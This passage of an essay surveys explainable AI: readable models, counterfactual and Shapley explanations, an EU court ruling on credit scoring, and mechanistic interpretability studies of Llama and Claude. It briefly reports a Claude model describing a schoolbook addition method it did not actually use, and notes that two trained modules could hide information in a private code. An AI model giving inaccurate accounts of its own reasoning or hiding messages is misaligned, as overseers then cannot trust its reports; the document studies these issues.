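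Ratings of this kind show how often a method wins but not by how much. The rankings therefore also include "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets. It is 20.6 per cent for the explainable boosting machine, 16.7 for CatBoost and 4.4 for Kumo-Tabular, so the readable model is slightly behind the tree methods and both are well behind the newest networks. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of tabular foundation models over tree methods at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, but it tested an earlier generation of foundation models.

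These results count against the broadest version of Rudin's claim. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) writes that complex networks have made no noticeable progress on many "noisy" problems, where cases with identical facts can turn out differently, and cannot do so. Yet Erickson and colleagues excluded data generated by a fixed formula, so the newest networks' advantage is not limited to artificial problems. The heart-attack study found no real advantage for two tabular foundation models, but both dated from 2025, and their standard versions rate close to the explainable boosting machine on TabArena.

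Rudin and Caruana could still answer that these contests reward the wrong thing. Caruana points out that a model gains accuracy on test data by predicting that asthma lowers risk. Some of the networks' lead may come from similar patterns, though a ranking doesn't show how much. Rudin reports that when her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains by reading their models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting those mistakes.

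A readable model may be less accurate than an opaque one, so a hospital has to measure the difference on its own problem. One of Rudin's proposals would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are.

### Many good models

Rudin also gives a mathematical reason to expect the loss to be small. The argument starts from the fact, discussed in the previous section, that many models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that predict nearly as well as the best one.

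Suppose this set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models, and that every complicated model has a simple one close to it. Then every wide enough neighbourhood contains a simple model that is nearly as accurate as the best.

Noise enlarges the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. For example, two borrowers may have identical files, but one later loses his job. A complicated model can fit such accidents in the training data, but it will do worse on new borrowers, so engineers have to use simpler models. A larger fraction of these simpler models perform almost as well as the best. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with only seven end points that was right about 72 per cent of the time, the same as an eight-layer neural network.

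By the same argument, an explanation added afterwards is likely to fail. A simple model of loan default only has to predict as well as the noise allows, but a simple imitation of a particular network has to reproduce that network's outputs. Those outputs contain no noise, so any simplification shows up as error.

Neither assumption always holds. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the set can be tiny when outcomes follow exactly from a complicated rule. Its size also depends on what counts as "nearly as well". A readable model that performs two percentage points worse than the best one belongs to the set if the hospital accepts a loss of three points, but not if it accepts a loss of only one.

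When many models are about equally accurate, they can reach the same decision for different reasons. In the FICO data, one column was an outside estimate of the applicant's risk. Scrambling it raised the loss of an inscrutable boosted-tree model by 18 per cent, but raised the loss of the best readable model by only 1 per cent. A refused applicant could get a faithful explanation from the readable model, even though an equally accurate model would have refused him for other reasons. Rudin and colleagues regard this variety as an opportunity. Their programs can list every good model of a simple kind, including 1,365 small decision trees for predicting re-arrest, and let users pick one that fits their knowledge and their idea of fairness.

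### Causes, images and text

A curve shows an association, however easy it is to read. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a fact and retraining the model will change the curves for other facts. Caruana says that whether a model is right depends on its use. An insurer who wants to know how many asthmatics will die under current care can use the asthma term as is, but a doctor deciding on treatment has to correct it.

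Rudin replies that prediction and causal inference are separate tasks. Past crimes help predict future ones without causing them, so a model that predicts crime need not be causal. To study causes, she prefers to match people who are almost identical except for the factor in question and compare their outcomes. Anyone can inspect the matched groups. But matching works only if the records include every confounder and there are comparable people to match, so it would not work for the asthmatics in the invented hospital.

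The view has least to offer for images and text. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate both, and she attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Her explanation suits labelling pictures better than writing. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem because many different words can follow the same sentence, yet no readable model can do what a language model does. More likely, the other assumption fails, because no simple model performs nearly as well as the complicated ones.

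Some researchers have tried to build networks that are readable by design. Rudin describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as a sparrow's head or throat. It adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which her colleagues built it. People can see which parts matched, but the network computes the similarities from features that nobody chose, so they may not see why two parts count as alike. Caruana and others have also built neural additive models, in which a small network produces each curve. People can read the curves, but the model still needs separate, named facts as inputs, and neither it nor the bird network writes text.

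Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions where building a readable model is impractical. Rudin's stronger proposal would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Under this ban, a court could still use a language model to summarise a defendant's file, but not to predict his next arrest if a three-rule model predicted it equally well.

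## The case for explaining a decision by changing its inputs

A lender that refuses to replace its opaque model with a readable one, or to publish its formula, can still tell an applicant what would have changed the outcome. Anyone who can run the model can find this out by changing the entries on the form and running the model again, without knowing how it works inside.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that telling people which changes to the inputs would have changed a decision would serve them better than explaining the model's internal logic. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. This statement, called a counterfactual explanation, helps her understand the refusal, gives her grounds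 to contest it if the bank has her income wrong, and tells her what to aim for before she applies again. A description of a network with millions of adjustable numbers would be hard to use for any of these purposes.

### Finding the nearest change

Many different changes could reverse a refusal, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest:

arg min<sub>*x*′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

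Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *x*′ is an altered version, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for that version and *y*′ is the score she needs. The first term penalises versions that miss the needed score, and *d* penalises versions that are far from her real data. The program keeps raising λ, the weight on the first penalty, until the altered version scores close enough to *y*′. Unlike training, this search changes the data and keeps the model fixed.

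To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |*x*<sub>k</sub> − *x*′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

where MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation of fact *k*, meaning that half of all people lie within that distance of the median. Dividing by it puts salaries and ages on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only a few facts, which are easier to explain.

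*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. Suppose the median absolute deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $6,000 for balances.

| Change | Total | Distance |
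|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 0 |
| Salary rises to $100,000 | $225,000 | 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25 |
| Balance rises to $30,000 | $225,000 | 5,000 / 6,000 = 0.83 |

The nearest counterfactual is the higher balance, so the lender would tell her that she needed another $5,000 in the bank.

A poor measure of distance between the original and changed inputs produces absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest input changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race. When the researchers restricted race to its two valid values, the search returned an earlier grade average of 8.4 for a student whose actual average was 2.7. The scaled distance gave sensible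 answers. For example, one Black student would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the entrance exam.

That answer showed that the network used race. But as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part. If a different address would also have got the Finnish applicant his loan, the lender could have truthfully told him only about the address, and he might never have learned that his gender and mother tongue counted against him. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which helps, but the lender still chooses which ones they see.

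### Advice has to follow causes in the world

The search treated the applicant's salary and balance as if one could change without the other. Karimi and colleagues point out that people who earn more also save more. In their example, customers save 30 per cent of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*

*U* stands for everything else that affects a customer's balance. For this applicant it is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000 and *U* stays the same, her balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, and she gets the loan. A lender that told her to earn $100,000 would be asking for an increase two and a half times as large as she needs. The calculation follows Pearl's method for counterfactuals.

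Advice that ignores causes can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers whose model predicts a better rice harvest at a higher altitude if nothing else changes. But moving uphill lowers the temperature by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the prediction may not improve at all. They prove that, in general, making just the changes named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the changed inputs don't affect the model's other inputs.

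They therefore search for actions instead of altered descriptions:

*A*\* = arg min<sub>*A*</sub> cost(*A*), subject to *h*(*x*<sub>*A*</sub>) ≠ *h*(*x*)

*A* is a set of interventions, *x*<sub>*A*</sub> is the person's data after those interventions have had all their effects, and *h* is the decision. On German credit records, the older method advised a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 to wait six years. The new method advised him to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which took 42 per cent less effort by the researchers' measure. For 50 people whom the model had marked as bad risks, the older method's advice took 39 per cent more effort on average than the new method's when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree.

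Those savings depend on the causal equations, which Karimi and colleagues estimated by fitting straight lines to the records, and no applicant tried the advice. The savings also depend on how one compares a year's wait with a smaller loan.

Wachter and colleagues knew their method ignored causal links and gave two reasons for accepting this. First, people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their files, and a mistake in one entry doesn't change the entries that a real change would affect. If a clerk mistypes a salary, the recorded bank balance stays the same. Second, they thought lenders would struggle to build accurate causal models and explain them to customers. The first reason applies to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, but not to one who is deciding what to do next. The second is a real difficulty, but ignoring causal links still leaves that applicant with advice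 that may be needlessly hard to carry out.

Even causally correct advice may improve only the score and not the chance of repayment, as with the lender that marked down recent movers.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

A counterfactual explanation includes only the facts that would have to change for the decision to be different. Feature attribution instead gives every input a score. The SHAP method bases its scores on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort.

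Imagine revealing an applicant's facts to the model one at a time. Let *v*(*T*) be the output we would expect if the model had only the set of facts *T*. The contribution of a fact is the change in *v* when we reveal it. This can depend on which facts came first, so the Shapley value averages the contribution over every possible order. For fact *j* out of *n*:

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> [*v*(*T* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*T*)] / [*n* · C(*n* − 1, |*T*|)]

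The sum covers every set *T* that leaves out *j*, |*T*| is the number of facts in *T*, and C(*n* − 1, |*T*|) is the number of such sets of that size. The φs add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

A model cannot run with blank inputs, so to calculate *v* we must fill in the facts we have not revealed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show how much depends on how we fill them in. Suppose that *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 for people who own a home, *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 for people with buildings insurance, and each is otherwise 0. In the lender's records the two are always equal, and each value has probability one half. The model reads only the first, so *f*(*x*) = *x*<sub>1</sub>. The applicant owns an insured home, so her input is (1, 1).

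*Conditioning* fills in the missing inputs from people who share the revealed ones, while *intervening* sets the revealed inputs and fills in the rest from everybody.

| Facts revealed | *v* when conditioning | *v* when intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Home only | 1 | 1 |
| Insurance only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value averages an input's contribution over the two possible orders. Under conditioning, insurance adds 1/2 if we reveal it first, because an insured applicant must own a home, and nothing if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Home ownership also gets 1/4, by the same reasoning. Under intervening, insurance adds nothing in either order and gets 0, while home ownership adds 1/2 in both and gets 1/2.

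Janzing and colleagues argue that intervening is right. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however homes and insurance are connected in the world, and changing the insurance entry doesn't change this program's output. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined it by conditioning but used intervening as an approximation because conditioning is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the correct calculation, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" it. In their tests on linear models, intervening came closer to each input's true contribution. But they calculated the true contribution from the model's own weights, which assumes that the question is about the model.

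*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that intervening also has a problem, because it feeds the model combinations of inputs unlike those in its training data, such as an insured building with no owner. The model's outputs for such cases may mean little. Conditioning avoids such combinations but needs a second model of how people's characteristics are related, which may also be wrong.

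Some researchers want a method to credit facts that the model never receives, as conditioning did for body mass index in the tests by Chen and colleagues. If a lender deletes mother tongue from its model but keeps home address, conditioning can show that mother tongue still helps to predict the score, because Swedish speakers live in particular places. Chen and colleagues concluded that neither conditioning nor changing the inputs was right for every purpose.

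*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead proposes intervening on the facts in the world and letting the effects spread to the other inputs. If owning a home causes people to buy insurance, the method gives home ownership 1/2 and insurance 0 in the example. If insurance caused people to own homes, it would give each 1/4. The records fit both causal directions equally well, so users need causal knowledge from another source.

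The dispute continues. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops the conditioning approach but warns against presenting it as the only defensible one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to name the version they compute. Otherwise, a reader who sees a score of 1/4 for insurance cannot tell whether the model uses insurance at all.

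One way around the problem is to score related facts together. Home and insurance get a joint score of 1/2 by either calculation, but that score does not show which of them the model uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores cannot properly describe some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

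Even if everyone agreed on one version, an applicant could not safely use it to decide what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for all methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

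Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, the average score is 50 and an applicant scores 40. Completeness requires the attribution for her income to be −10, the difference between her score and the average. She wants to know how a small change in her income would affect her score, but she can't learn that from the attribution, which would be −10 whether another £1,000 a year would raise her score or lower it.

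The general theorem assumes that the model could be any of a large family of functions, including those made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. It also assumes that the comparison group includes some cases outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score, some model in the family has both. One can keep the function the same near her and change it elsewhere until the average gives the desired score.

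It follows that no test based only on the attribution can reliably tell one kind of local behaviour from another:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test is meant to detect models in which a higher income hurts the applicant. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of detecting any such model. Its specificity is its lowest probability of correctly clearing a model in which a higher income helps. For a coin toss, sensitivity equals one minus specificity. If the test always has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting models in which a higher income hurts, it must have about the same chance of a false alarm for some models in which it helps.

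The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the family, but attributions can still help in particular cases, as they did with Chen and colleagues' loan applicants. Most methods are also right about linear models. So Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary trained networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only small changes near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

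A negative score for income therefore does not show that earning more would help, and a score of zero does not show that income is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the second mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry rules had no effect on the trial's survival result.

Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs, and a user wants to know whether changes of up to 5 per cent in ten features can move it by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, but for one feature the chance of detection after *n* runs is 1 − 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>, which passes 90 per cent at five runs. A lender can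 easily do five runs for one entry on a form. Wachter and colleagues' search also works by querying the model directly, so the theorem gives a lender a reason to prefer counterfactual explanations to attributions.

Attributions may also change when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result also holds with conditioning, because equally good models can still rank the features differently.

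### Whether an explanation needs a causal model

Janzing and colleagues needed only one piece of causal knowledge, that a program's inputs cause its output. Amir-Hossein Karimi, one of the researchers behind the loan example, argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) that a full explanation needs much more. He sorts requests for explanation into six questions about the data, the model and the individual decision, such as which factors generated the data and why the decision would have differed for other inputs. He proves that the true causal model of the system is enough to answer all six, and that any other causal model gives at least one wrong answer.

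The second result is weaker than it sounds. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives, and assumes that the six questions can tell any two causal models apart, so a wrong model must get at least one of them wrong. He defends the theorems as an ideal for judging practical methods, but admits that they replace one hard problem with another. Hidden confounders can lead a search for the true model to the wrong one, the data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal models may fit the same records.

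Karimi also accepts that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases, and that the causal knowledge people need depends on their purpose. This concession resolves much of the disagreement with Wachter and colleagues. A customer looking for a mistake in her file needs to know how the program responds to its inputs, which the lender can find out by experiment without the whole causal model. A customer planning her next application needs some causal knowledge of her own finances, but in the loan example that was only one equation for her savings.

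### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this is not a binding right to an explanation, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a non-binding introductory passage.

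The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took the opposite view in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. It also sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

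The agency had produced only the score, and the operator had refused the contract. An earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, covers this situation. Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under that ruling, a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the agency's formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers. The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation", but that the agency must instead explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every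 step would meet this standard. The agency also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

The judgment then comes close to recommending counterfactual explanations. For profiling of this kind, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent changes in her data would have led to a different result, though the judgment leaves that decision to the court. A single sentence about income might still fall short, because it would not show which other data had counted. Explaining how the result changes with each item of data would fit the judgment better.

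A list of Shapley values would be riskier. If the agency calculated them by conditioning, it could tell CK that a fact had contributed to her score when its program had never read that fact, as with the insurance in the two-feature example. Calculating them by intervening would avoid this error, but a fact that the program did use could still have a Shapley value of zero.

The Court based the right on people's ability to give their point of view and contest a decision. It did not require companies to advise customers on how to qualify next time, so a company could comply without the causal knowledge that Karimi and colleagues want such advice to be based on.

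Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. CK could not run the agency's program herself to check what the agency had told her, but a court with the formula and her data could.

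## The case for tracing the mechanism inside the network

A court that has a credit agency's program can change the entries on a form, but it can also stop the program partway, replace a number it has just computed, and let the program finish. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work inside, do this with networks that have billions of adjustable numbers. They hope to find the steps that actually led to an output, so that people can keep a complicated model and still know how it reached its decision.

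A neural network fits the definition of a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its file contains the function that produces each activation from earlier ones. Someone who studies loan defaults has to estimate such functions from records and worry about confounders that nobody recorded. Someone who studies a network already has the functions, and can set any activation to any value, run the same case again and see what the network would have done. (If the model picks its words partly at random, the experimenter has to keep the random numbers the same.)

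This complete causal model is still not an explanation, because nobody can take in billions of numbers. Researchers therefore look for a much smaller causal model that matches the network on a particular task. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the inability to see inside these models is a legal obstacle to using them for mortgage decisions, which lenders must by law be able to explain. To remove that obstacle, an account of the mechanism would have to be short as well as true. The CJEU held that a complex formula does not amount to an explanation, and a list of activations would explain even less.

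### Replacing one activation at a time

The basic experiment is activation patching. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a network that names sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of how much energy a sound has at each pitch and moment. They gave the network the sound of a vacuum cleaner and saved its activations, then gave it the sound of rain. The network recognised both. Finally, they ran the rain again, but replaced one component's output with the one saved from the vacuum cleaner and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

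The component was a group of neurons, units that each compute a single number, in the first of the network's blocks. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The researchers repeated the experiment for the matching group in every other block, one at a time. Replacing the group in any one of the first three blocks changed the answer.

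Patching is an intervention in Pearl's sense, so it can separate activations that affect the answer from those that only vary with it. Researchers swap in an activation from another run to test what information a component carries. They can also replace the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to test whether the component matters.

Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

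Δ*M* ≈ (∂*M*/∂*f*) · (*f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*))

*M* is a measure of the output, such as the score for "vacuum cleaner", and *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x̃*) are the component's activations in the two runs. The derivative shows how *M* responds to a tiny change in each activation, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every component. The estimate assumes *M* changes linearly with the activations, so it can be wrong when the activations differ greatly between the two runs.

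Even an exact result leaves many questions unanswered. The experiment on sounds shows that information distinguishing the sound of a vacuum cleaner from that of rain passes through the early blocks, but not whether those blocks respond to pitch, loudness or some feature that has no name, or what the later blocks do with that information.

### Testing a claim about the steps

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test, called causal abstraction, for claims about what a network computes. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task and specifies which of the network's activations correspond to each variable. She then makes the same intervention in the small model and in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree.

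Suppose a network adds three numbers. A researcher thinks that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, then adds *c*, and that one group of activations holds *S*. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6), where *S* is 9, and copies that group of activations into a run on (1, 2, 3), where *S* would normally be 3 and the output 6. If she is right, the network will add 9 to *c*, which is still 3, and output 12.

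An output of 12 would not settle the matter, though. With these inputs, the network would also output 12 if the activations held *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*. Copying the same activations into a run on (1, 3, 7) would distinguish the three possibilities:

| What the activations hold | Copied from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) | Copied from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 7 = 16 |
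| *b* + *c* | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| *a* + *c* | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network gives the output that the small model predicts. A low score is evidence against the small model or the researcher's choice of activations. A high score supports both, but only for the kinds of input tested, and more than one small model can score well. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained numbers.

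A variable such as *S* may also be spread over many neurons, each of which does other work as well. Distributed alignment search, another method from Geiger and colleagues, handles this by swapping only part of each activation:

*h* = *h*<sub>o</sub> + *R*(*R*<sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>c</sub> − *R*<sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>o</sub>)

*h*<sub>o</sub> is the list of activations in the run the researcher alters, and *h*<sub>c</sub> is the list from the other run. The matrix *R* picks out a few directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and the swap changes *h*<sub>o</sub> only along those directions. A training program finds *R* by searching for directions that make the swaps produce the predicted results, without changing the network. Because the program picks directions that succeed on the input pairs used in the search, the score that matters is the one on other pairs.

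### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied these methods to Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta. The work came from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. The researchers asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. For intervals of up to a year, the model named the right month 82 per cent of the time.

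Feucht and colleagues found that Llama finds the month that falls six after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. A natural guess had been that it starts at August and moves six places round a circle of twelve, because its activations for the twelve months form a circle and earlier researchers had found that small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic compute with circles.

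They first located where the model combines the month with the interval. In one swap, they took the starting month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". If the swap worked, the model would answer December, two months after October, instead of June. Such swaps worked almost every time just before the neurons of layer 18, one of the steps in which the model processes its text. Just after those neurons, their accuracy dropped by about 80 percentage points, but the researchers could swap the answer instead. The neurons of layer 18 had evidently used the month and the interval to produce something new.

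Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between different kinds of question. They ran "6+8=" and copied the resulting activations into questions about months. The model then named February, the month that corresponds to 14, about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. They also copied activations from "six months after August" into unrelated sums, and the model tended to output 14. Across all the month questions, more than 60 per cent of these swaps produced the predicted sum, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. None of the swaps into sums made the model more likely to name a month.

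The best evidence against the circle of twelve comes from questions with the same answer. The answer is March whether the interval and the starting month add up to 3 or 15, and on a circle of twelve those are the same point. But when the researchers copied the activations from these questions into an addition problem, the model output different numbers for the two, so it still represented them differently at layer 18.

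The swaps also showed where some of the errors came from. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When activations were taken from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, they still produced the correct sum, such as 30, in 63 per cent of swaps. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, such as 30 into June. Changing the questions and rerunning the model would have shown that it often fails when the answer falls in a later year, but not which step was at fault.

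The addition itself is stranger than the conversion to numbers. In Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized language models turned out to represent numbers on a helix and to add by manipulating it. Feucht and colleagues describe the same kind of representation as a set of circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* sits at the point (cos 2π*n*/*T*, sin 2π*n*/*T*), so its position depends only on the remainder after dividing *n* by *T*. Llama uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and adds on each of them separately:

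| Period of the circle | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The circles of 50 and 100 also give 14, the only number below 100 that fits all six results. 114 fits them too, which may be why the model sometimes output 114 after a swap. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not track hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small.

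They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Keeping these 28 and setting the layer's other neurons to zero left accuracy at 86 per cent. Two of the 28 deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, which lie very close to it on the large circles.

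The researchers also tried steering, which means pushing the activations towards a chosen value. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the model should answer July. If the researchers move the activations to the positions for 6 on the circles, the model should answer June. Steering moved the model's answers towards the intended targets for months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Feucht and colleagues say this may mean the circles alone cannot fully override the model's later computation. Goodfire's plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls its own story "compelling, but incomplete".

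Steering is weak evidence on its own, because an activation ten times its usual size could have effects it never has in normal use. The swaps between sums and months are better evidence, because they copy values the model itself produced. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. It also leaves out how the model converts the sum back into a month, where many of the errors arise.

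Llama's method is arithmetically sound, as far as it has been traced, but it departs from human habit. Some people would also number the months and add, but nobody works out the remainders on six circles at once. Llama can also find the month yet does badly when asked directly for the remainder of a number divided by 12, which is an unfamiliar combination of abilities. Asking a model to describe its method may not reveal any of this. A Claude model that added 36 and 59 by an unusual method described the one taught in schools.

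### Turning activations into text

Feucht and colleagues could test for addition because they already knew how addition works. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a small causal model to test. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that can suggest one and applied it to its own Claude models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains a pair of language models to translate activations into English and back.

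The activation verbalizer receives the list of activations at one point in a text and writes a short description. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the numbers. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training reduces the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the original list, *z* is the description and AR(*z*) is the reconstruction. The double bars with the square mean that one adds up the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

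Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged their autoencoder by comparing its loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation. If the guess has a loss of 10 and the autoencoder has a loss of 3, the autoencoder explains 1 − 3/10, or 70 per cent, of the variance. Theirs explained 60 to 80 per cent. The descriptions therefore carry most of the information in the activations, but they could miss the part that decided a particular output.

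A description can achieve a low loss without being true or even readable. For example, the two modules could communicate in a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour by editing one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written anything. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations at the line break. When the change was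 large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings for the second line, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced made little sense. The result is still evidence that the description captured something that influenced the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest reasons for the failures, including that the plan may be spread over several words or matter more at another layer.

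The descriptions also contain false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the verbalizer's output included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. The errors are usually in the details rather than the theme, as when a description of a passage about a dynasty names a king whom the passage does not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

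The tool is therefore better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and it still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions kept referring to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The evidence for the explanation was this data, which people could inspect.

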